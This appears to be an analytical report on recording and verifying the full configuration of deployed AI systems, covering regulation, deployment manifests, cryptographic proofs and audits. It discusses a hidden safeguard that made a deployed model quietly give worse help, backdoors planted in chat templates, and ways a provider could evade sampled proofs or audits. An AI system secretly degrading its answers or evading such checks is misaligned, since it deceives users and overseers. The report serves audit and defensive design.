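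In the second pilot, they completed the inventory for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on the laboratory's own AI platform. Many questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to check. They recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and splitting the form in two, because a developer knows about training and a deployer knows about servers and updates. They also concluded that a list of components doesn't show how they combine to create a weakness. The Claude Code caching bug, which was not part of their study, is a good example because every component was official and the fault lay in what one of them did to the conversation.

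The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces many of the questions with automated scans. It has 41 fields, eight of them mandatory. A scan computes a hash of every file in a model package, checks for file formats that can run hidden code when loaded, and writes the results to a signed file.

Nathanson and colleagues tested a scanner on a quantized copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The scanner accepted the genuine file, blocked a second file in an unsafe format, and rejected a third in which they had changed a single byte.

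These results are clear, but the tests covered the easy part. Nathanson and colleagues also tried to detect from the model's behavior whether its data had been contaminated, using the probabilities it assigns to sequences of text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this probe scored 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in the control. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 50% of the contaminated cases and 26.7% of the control cases. Guessing would flag about 5%, so given the control result, the sample of 30 was probably far too small. The researchers treat such probes as a way to decide what to examine further and don't use them to certify anything.

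A weight-lineage record would strengthen AIRS at one of its weaker points, the evidence for a model's ancestry. Its 41 fields include a fine-tuned model's base model and declared family. The scanner can hash the file it has, but the file's ancestry is still only the publisher's claim. A chain of training proofs would replace that claim with evidence. The record would not replace the scans of file formats or the tests of behavior.

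AIRS covers the tokenizer, quantization and adapters as well as the weights. It also checks a model's settings for hidden templates, where Liu and Tsai warn that attackers can plant a backdoor. But Nathanson and colleagues leave out tools, document collections, agents and most of the deployment. They chose this scope because a scanner can verify a file, and they acknowledge that it understates the risk of the whole system. AIRS also needs a file to scan, so it offers little to customers who use a closed model through an API.

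Nathanson and colleagues compared their fields with those of SPDX and CycloneDX 1.6. They found good agreement with SPDX on a model's identity and test results, but very little with CycloneDX, which they describe as centered on software components. This looks too harsh, since OWASP says CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5, and the 2026 guide shows how to give each quantized copy of a model its own identifier. They are right, however, that neither format had a proper place for scan results when they looked in October 2025.

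### The EU AI Act: models and systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It needs further components to become an AI system, and the Act's recitals give a user interface as an example. The duties for models therefore roughly concern the function f_θ, while the duties for systems concern the larger function F.

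Under Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's design, training and data for the authorities, and give a shorter set of documents to companies that build on it. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. A training provenance record would be strong evidence for the account of the training, but it would satisfy only part of these duties because the documents also cover matters such as intended tasks, acceptable use and energy consumption.

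For a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness or sorts job applications, Annex IV requires documentation of the whole system. The documentation must include the other software the system interacts with, the versions in use, any pre-trained third-party components and the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime. The lineage record would cover only a small part of this.

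The bank's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because it answers questions about fees and doesn't decide who gets a loan. The most complete set of documents the Act requires would therefore not exist for it. The same was probably true of Grok on X.

Model providers can sign the July 2025 Code of Practice to help show that they comply. For the most capable models, signatories report to the EU's AI Office and update the report after material changes. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computation when the model is in use. Only further training would add an entry to a lineage record. A new system prompt or a weaker safeguard would require an update if it materially changed the model's behavior or undermined the provider's case that the risks were acceptable.

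The duties for newly released general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis still described the obligations that parallel the G7 guidance as binding "once in effect". A supplier should check the current text of the Act before relying on any date in the 2024 version.

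### What US agencies may ask a vendor

The US government's rules for buying language models address prompts and filters much more directly. On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It carries out an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. National security systems are exempt.

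Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. None of these necessarily includes the system prompt. If an agency decides that it needs more, it may ask about:

- the system prompts, especially how they tell the model to respond when information is incomplete or contested
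- the kinds of output that moderation and safety filters restrict
- changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model, such as added classifiers, system prompts, filters or fine-tuning
- tests for bias and their methods
- any training outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules

Vought also tells agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

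A valid weight-lineage record is mostly irrelevant here. It could support a vendor's account of the training, including fine-tuning by a reseller. It wouldn't show which country the training took place in, since a proof of the computation is the same wherever the computer is. It also wouldn't show that a model is neutral. The New York Times found that Grok's political answers changed with its system prompt, so an agency worried about political slant has good reason to ask for the prompt first.

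The memo leaves much to each agency. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, turns several of the optional requests into a standard contract clause. On request, a contractor must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behavior. It must also re-verify every year that the system complies. If the contractor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract. The clause doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

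The clause also requires advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings, if the changes are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. The list omits system prompts, retrieval sources and tools, although the department can ask about system prompts at any time. A contractor could argue that a new system prompt line allowing "politically incorrect" claims is a matter of tone and needs no notice. The word "material" has the same weakness that led Abraham and Bucknall to propose measurable triggers.

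The requests also produce descriptions, which an agency can't easily compare with the running system. Lawfare criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, although the Department of Energy also tells its officers to support independent testing. The second is slightly overstated, because agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. An agency can still decide that a change isn't practicable, and the memo expires two years after its date unless the budget office extends it.

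### Secrecy and paperwork

A lineage record is compatible with the memo's protection of weights because it contains only cryptographic commitments to them. System prompts and filter rules are harder to protect this way because a buyer has to read them to judge their content. For details that a vendor can't disclose directly, Foley suggests an outside security review, tiered disclosure under stricter confidentiality, or escrow, in which a third party holds the information until an agreed event.

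Vought acknowledges that resellers may be unable to answer, because what they know depends on whether the developer cooperates. Foley therefore advises buyers to require vendors to pass the same disclosure duties on to their own suppliers. This would help when the supplier is a small subcontractor, but a small vendor probably has little power to impose new terms on the company whose model it rents.

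Keeping the documents current may prove the larger obstacle. Nathanson and colleagues found manual entry unsustainable even for models, whose files stay the same between releases. Prompts, corpora and filters can change every day. Foley wants vendors to update their inventories whenever they retrain a model or change a component or important dataset. An escrow agent who received Grok's system prompt in May 2025 and no later version would have held an outdated text by July.

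## Whether the record should be extended, and in what form

The parts of a deployed system change at different speeds and belong to different companies, so no single way of recording them will probably suit them all. This table lists the parts, most with a case in which that part mattered.

| Part | Who controls it | How often it changes | Can anyone commit to it? | Secret? | Best evidence for outsiders |
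|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (GPT-4o's April update) | Developer | Every few weeks or months | Yes | Usually, unless open | Proof for small fine-tunes, attestation of the loaded file |
| Serving software (Anthropic's 2025 faults) | Host | Any day | Yes | Usually | Attestation |
| System prompt (Grok) | Developer, product company or both | Within minutes or not for months | Yes | Often | Proof or attestation |
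| Harness (Claude Code) | Product company | Every few days | Yes | Sometimes | Attestation |
| Company's own documents (the bank's price list) | Product company | Up to hourly | Yes | Often | Proof of search |
| Open web (Grok 4's surname) | Nobody | Constantly | Only to the pages fetched | No | Declaration |
| Installed tool (postmark-mcp) | Supplier, but the user picks the version | With each release | Yes | Rarely | User's own hash check |
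| Remote tool | Supplier | Any time | Only the supplier | Usually | Declaration, or attestation if the supplier offers it |
| Safety classifiers and thresholds (Claude Fable 5) | Developer or product company | Every few weeks | Yes | Often | Attestation |
| Router and aliases (Gemini 2.5 Pro preview) | Provider | Any time | Yes | Partly | Declaration so far |

Divided control is a bigger obstacle than cryptography, which is rarely a problem because almost every part can have a commitment. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically nobody can observe all the components and how they interact. The developer, the host, the product company and the user each manage some parts and see little of the rest, so no single company could honestly sign for every row of the table. Neumann and colleagues describe how this affects prompts.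 If a product starts to show bias against some group, its maker can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, one that another company added earlier, or the two together.

### The argument for extension

The case for recording more than the weights rests on three premises:

1. A provenance record should connect published evaluations to the systems people use.
2. The results of an evaluation depend on the configuration around the weights.
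3. A weight-lineage record doesn't identify that configuration.

If all three are true, a weight-lineage record alone doesn't connect evaluations to the systems people use.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. The second has good experimental support, such as the gap between chatbots and their API models, although large differences in ability mostly remain when the harness changes. The third follows from what the record contains.

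Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the best reason to accept it. They propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system, mostly through an API, and largely takes the company's word for the rest. From the second level up, the auditor must also verify that the models and systems examined are the ones the company deploys. This guards against what they call abstraction errors, in which someone judges a whole system or company from one part of it, such as a model tested in isolation.

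But people also use weight-lineage records for other purposes. A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained on its books, and a government may want to know whether a training run kept to an agreed limit. Neither needs the system prompt, so the first premise holds only for readers who treat the record as evidence of how a product behaves. Many buyers probably will treat it that way, since "verified provenance" sounds like a statement about the product.

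The argument shows that something has to identify the configuration, but not that the weight-lineage record has to do it.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reaches a similar conclusion from the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The safeguard made the deployed system give worse help without saying so, even though that training target had not changed. Forethought worries that companies could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to change its answers for one political party or person. Governments could also press companies to use these methods.

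Forethought proposes that companies add a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system to the model spec, which describes how a model should behave. Companies could also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, which would give employees a clear reason to speak out if the company broke its pledge. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to follow.

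A system spec describes what the system should do, while a provenance record would identify what the system consists of. An auditor needs the spec to judge a test result and the record to know which system produced it.

Even a perfect record of a system's parts would not predict how they behave together. It could only establish which combination someone tested. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to fit that classification. The employee's momentary stress ends up as a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, and an auditor who checked the parts one by one could miss the problem.

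### Objections and replies

One objection is that there is too much to record, and that nobody would read a public history of it all. Prompts and document collections can change hourly, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies also make versions for a single customer or government agency, possibly with different guardrails.

A program can compare two short values and report which part changed, so nobody has to compare entries by hand. A customer also needs only the entries for its own version, most of which will match everyone else's. Testing is harder, since no company can repeat its safety evaluations every hour. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major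 changes and automatic monitoring of the rest. Frequent change is therefore a reason to keep a dated record of changes, because that system needs one.

Disclosure is a more serious worry. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing safety-related system prompts could help attackers tailor jailbreaks to them. A commitment avoids most of this risk because it hides the text. It does reveal when the text changed, and an attacker might infer that a company has just repaired something, but that seems a minor drawback.

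Most prompt text may not be very sensitive. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found mostly operational instructions, with much less about values or refusals. A company could publish the routine lines and commit to the rest. The study doesn't fully answer the objection, because a few sensitive lines can matter more than hundreds of routine ones, and competitors may want the operational details.

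Hiding a prompt's text also has a drawback, because someone has to read the prompt to judge it. An auditor could read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits in general.

The third objection is that readers will trust a mixed record too much. If one document contains a proof of training, a hardware attestation and a supplier's unsupported statement, the proof may make the statement seem better supported than it is. One reply is to label each entry with its kind of evidence, as CycloneDX plans to do. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for software engineers, similarly advises marking a field as incomplete if a tool can't reliably observe the dependency.

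Labels help careful readers, but vendors will probably still write "cryptographically verified" on their sales pages. People can also read too much into an entry with a valid proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of proof costs, describes an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size and architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof of inference still verifies. The risk of such misreadings is a good reason to keep proved and declared entries in separate documents, but not enough reason to reject extending the record.

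### Four designs

The simplest design keeps the weight-lineage record as it is and adds a statement of scope, such as "This record covers the training of the file with this hash. It is not evidence of which products use the file or how they behave." The statement is easy to add, and every other design should include it too.

A weight-only record also doesn't need a proof of every step. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a company that fine-tunes models for others seals a log of the training run and saves the full training state every g steps. Public randomness then selects some steps, and the auditor recomputes step i from the last saved state before it,

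κ = g⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

If the company saves a checkpoint every 100 steps (g = 100), a challenge to step 250 starts from step 200 and needs 50 steps of computation. Saving less often takes less storage but makes challenges require more computation. The company seals the log before anyone knows which steps the auditor will check, so it can't limit its honest work to those steps.

The second design extends the chain, so that an edited prompt or a new classifier adds a link just as another round of training does. This is attractive because there is only one thing to check. But a system prompt doesn't descend from the weights, and a classifier may descend from a different model. Two customers with different prompts would need two branches. If a company updated its documents every hour, the few links that describe training would be hard to find among the 8,760 added each year. This design would also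 mix proved and declared entries, which is the problem described in the third objection.

The third design keeps a separate record for each part and joins them in a deployment manifest, a list of commitments to all the parts of one release. Each supplier can sign its own record, and the company that runs the product signs the list. The manifest could copy the layout used by SLSA, a framework for recording how software is built. An SLSA provenance record names the finished product, then lists the type of build, the parameters, the dependencies and the builder.

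Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a system for proving replies from commercial APIs, separates the parts in a similar way. The published identifier is

model_id = H(ς ‖ C_W ‖ C_raw ‖ C_cfg)

where ς is a random number, C_W and C_raw commit to two forms of the weights, and C_cfg commits to the parts that change often, including hidden prompts. (The actual formula also includes a fixed label.) When the provider edits a prompt, it computes a new C_cfg and reuses the two commitments to the weights. The current version still has to repeat a one-time setup proof after such an edit. That proof took about an hour for a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the separation doesn't yet save as much as it should.

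The fourth design, *AEX* (Guan, 2026), gives the user a receipt for each reply. The provider signs a value that ties the user's request to the complete reply. If a trusted intermediary rewrites either one, it adds a signed receipt for the change. The provider's signature would also expose unofficial resellers that pretend to offer its model. An audit that Guan cites found 17 such services in 187 research papers. But the receipt doesn't identify the weights, and Guan states that it doesn't show that there were no hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems.

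*EigenAI* (2026) includes more in the request behind its receipt: the software container, the type of graphics chip, the decoding settings, the random seed and, where the prompt refers to documents or tool results, a Merkle root that commits to their contents. Anyone with the same environment can repeat the run and should get exactly the same reply.

The manifest is usually the best basis for an extended record. Receipts are a useful addition when people are likely to dispute individual replies, and they can stay short by citing a manifest for everything that doesn't change between requests.

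### A manifest for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's assistant is at release 41. The product team wants the assistant to mention the fee for withdrawing cash abroad when customers ask about travel, so it adds one sentence to the system prompt and publishes release 42. The codes below are invented and shortened.

| Part | What the entry fixes | Evidence | Release 41 | Release 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
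| Weights | Last commitment in the lineage record | Training proofs | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Serving build | Quantized file and the program that runs it | Attestation | b204 | b204 |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Both files | Attestation | 19fa | 19fa |
| System prompt | Full instructions, with tool descriptions | Attestation | e83d | **52b7** |
| Retrieval corpus | Key that signs the log of dated Merkle roots | Declaration | 0d96 | 0d96 |
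| Tools | Code and permissions | Attestation | a45c | a45c |
| Harness | Code | Attestation | 66e1 | 66e1 |
| Safety classifiers | Weights and blocking thresholds | Attestation | f07b | f07b |
| Router | Rules, and the name of the smaller model at an outside host | Declaration | 3b58 | 3b58 |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and length limit | Attestation | c9d2 | c9d2 |

The bank hashes the ten entries together into one value for the configuration:

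G_42 = H(7c1e ‖ b204 ‖ 19fa ‖ 52b7 ‖ … ‖ c9d2)

It then signs a log entry with the release number, the date, G_42, and a hash of the previous log entry. The attested program on the bank's servers loads the new prompt only if it matches the signed manifest.

The weight-lineage record needs no new link, and the suppliers of the other parts don't have to sign again. An auditor can see where to begin from the one code that changed. A finding about the training data cites only 7c1e, so it remains valid. A finding about how often the assistant gives investment advice cites G_41, so it lapses until the bank repeats the test.

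It doesn't specify where the auditor should stop. The new sentence will probably make the model search the price list more often, so the bank should test whole conversations about travel, not just the wording of the prompt.

If the new sentence causes problems, the bank can go back to the old prompt in release 43. As long as it reuses the old commitment, G_43 will equal G_41, and the earlier test results will apply again. This works because G excludes the date and the link to the previous entry. In a chain that only grows, each value would depend on the previous entry, so the same configuration would get a new value.

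The corpus entry names the key for a separate log of Merkle roots, so the bank doesn't need a new release for every document it uploads. A receipt can cite the exact root behind a reply.

### What proofs cost now

Proofs now take far fewer computing resources than they used to, but the amount still varies enormously. The figures below come mostly from Xia and colleagues, who collected published results and ran several systems themselves. zkLLM, DeepProve, Sable and Attestable's prover cover inference, and VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning.

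| Computation | System | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | VeriLoRA | 7 billion | 253 s |
| One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 s |
| A score on 512 test tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 s |
| Inference on 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s |
| Inference | DeepProve | 270 million | 0.7 s per token at its best rate |
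| Inference | Sable | 32 billion | 0.015 to 0.024 s per token |
| Inference | Attestable's prover | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token |

The hardware and exact guarantees differ between rows, so the table is only good for comparing orders of magnitude. The Sable row is calculated from *Sable* (2026), which reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token. That is 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM takes, although part of the gain comes from a faster chip. Sable isn't zero-knowledge yet, so it doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret.

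Proving a fine-tune is slow. At 253 seconds a step, the bank would need about 70 hours for 1,000 steps, which is tolerable for an update every few months. Memory may be the harder limit. Xia and colleagues found that one step for a model with 13 billion weights exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte chip but ran on an 80-gigabyte one. They also measured a slowdown of about 11,000 times for the 7-billion-weight model, whereas VeriLoRA's developers had reported roughly 1,000 times in their own tests.

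Replies are different because there are so many of them. If the assistant handles 100,000 replies a day, each with 1,000 tokens including the input, proving them all at 0.02 seconds per token would take two million seconds of chip time a day. That would keep about 23 chips busy around the clock. Proving a random 1% would take about a quarter of one chip's time.

Several designs commit to every computation and prove only some of them later. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a full run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one. The faster method assumes that different models leave statistically distinguishable traces, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) attaches a 224-byte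 commitment to each request. This slowed a request by 18.5% when the server processed it alone, but by at most 2.1% when it processed 32 together. The test for a substituted model is also statistical.

Another way to reduce the work of proving a reply is to prove only parts of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a complete run and proves a sample of the model's layers. Its largest test used Llama-2-70B. The paper doesn't claim that a small sample authenticates the entire run. Song also checks samples, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. With the default settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

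Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by serving a cheaper model. The settings are reasonable for that purpose but much less suitable for catching a small, deliberate change to a model's behavior.

### The completeness problem

Every entry in a manifest can be correct while the system contains an eleventh part that the manifest doesn't mention. The manifest shows that parts p_1 to p_10 have the listed contents. A user would like to know that

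y = F(p_1, …, p_10, x)

where x is now just the user's request and y the reply. If the provider adds an unlisted part e, the reply becomes F(p_1, …, p_10, e, x), but all ten commitments still match. Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5 could have been such a part.

Software build records have the same problem. VirtusLab explains that a list of declared inputs doesn't prove that a build used nothing else, because a script may have downloaded other files. SLSA's third build level requires a complete list of the parameters that outsiders control, so that they have no other way to influence the result, but only a best effort to list dependencies.

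According to the notes in *package v1*, a code library for SLSA records, nobody needs to verify the builder's internal parameters because the build system is already trusted. With a commercial AI model, the provider is the builder, and the internal parameters are its hidden prompts and switches, which are exactly what users want to check. A manifest can therefore use SLSA's layout, but it cannot assume that the builder is trusted.

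A better approach is to check the few points that every influence has to pass through. Three conditions would together rule out an unlisted part:

- every token in the model's input comes from a listed source
- the committed weights computed the output from that input
- the user received that output, or a version with every change on record

Song's system comes close to meeting the first condition. The proof covers how the provider assembled the full input from the request, the committed prompts and other labeled segments, so the provider could not add an extra instruction as Grok's faulty code did. Tool results have their own label, but the proof doesn't show that they are true. The proof also leaves out external classifiers, which need their own commitments and proofs.

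The second condition is where sampling causes trouble. An adapter on every layer would spoil most of the computation, and Song's checks would almost certainly catch it. A steering vector at a single layer is different, because the later layers correctly process the altered numbers. Suppose it spoils 5% of the computation in a group from which the proof draws 105 samples. The chance that all of them miss it is

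0.95^105 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. That sounds safe, but a provider can discard a failed proof and try again with new random values. Song allows for retries in the guarantee, which is one reason the threshold is so high. A full proof of inference would not have this weakness.

Guan's receipts help with the third condition only if the company that signs them is honest. They also include a small completeness check on the request. A user can name certain fields, and the commitment records which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't add one undetected.

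| Design | Would it expose an unlisted part? |
|---|---|
| Weight-lineage record with its scope stated | No |
| One extended chain | No |
| Manifest alone | No |
| Manifest with an attested program that accepts only listed parts | Yes, for anything inside that program |
| Signed receipt | No, if the signer is hiding the part |
| Receipt with a full proof of input and inference | Yes, up to the model's output |

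Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest large example of the fourth row.

Random audits take less work than checking every reply, but they can miss rare interventions. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditor who poses as an ordinary user, sends questions, and demands a proof as soon as each answer arrives. By then the provider has committed to its intermediate results and can't prepare a special answer. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. An auditor whose questions matched overall traffic would need to check about 10,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the safeguard at least once. If a provider targeted particular organizations, the auditor's account might never trigger the intervention. Users should therefore be able to demand proofs for the replies they receive.

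A record can be complete without being disclosed to users. A provider could write "give weaker answers about training language models" into its system prompt, commit to the prompt and produce a valid proof for every reply. The record would list everything that ran, but users still wouldn't know about the instruction.

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues combine technical evidence with access to people and buildings. At the third level, auditors could interview any relevant employee and examine any system, and the company's computing records would include proofs of training. The fourth level would add hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026, they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.
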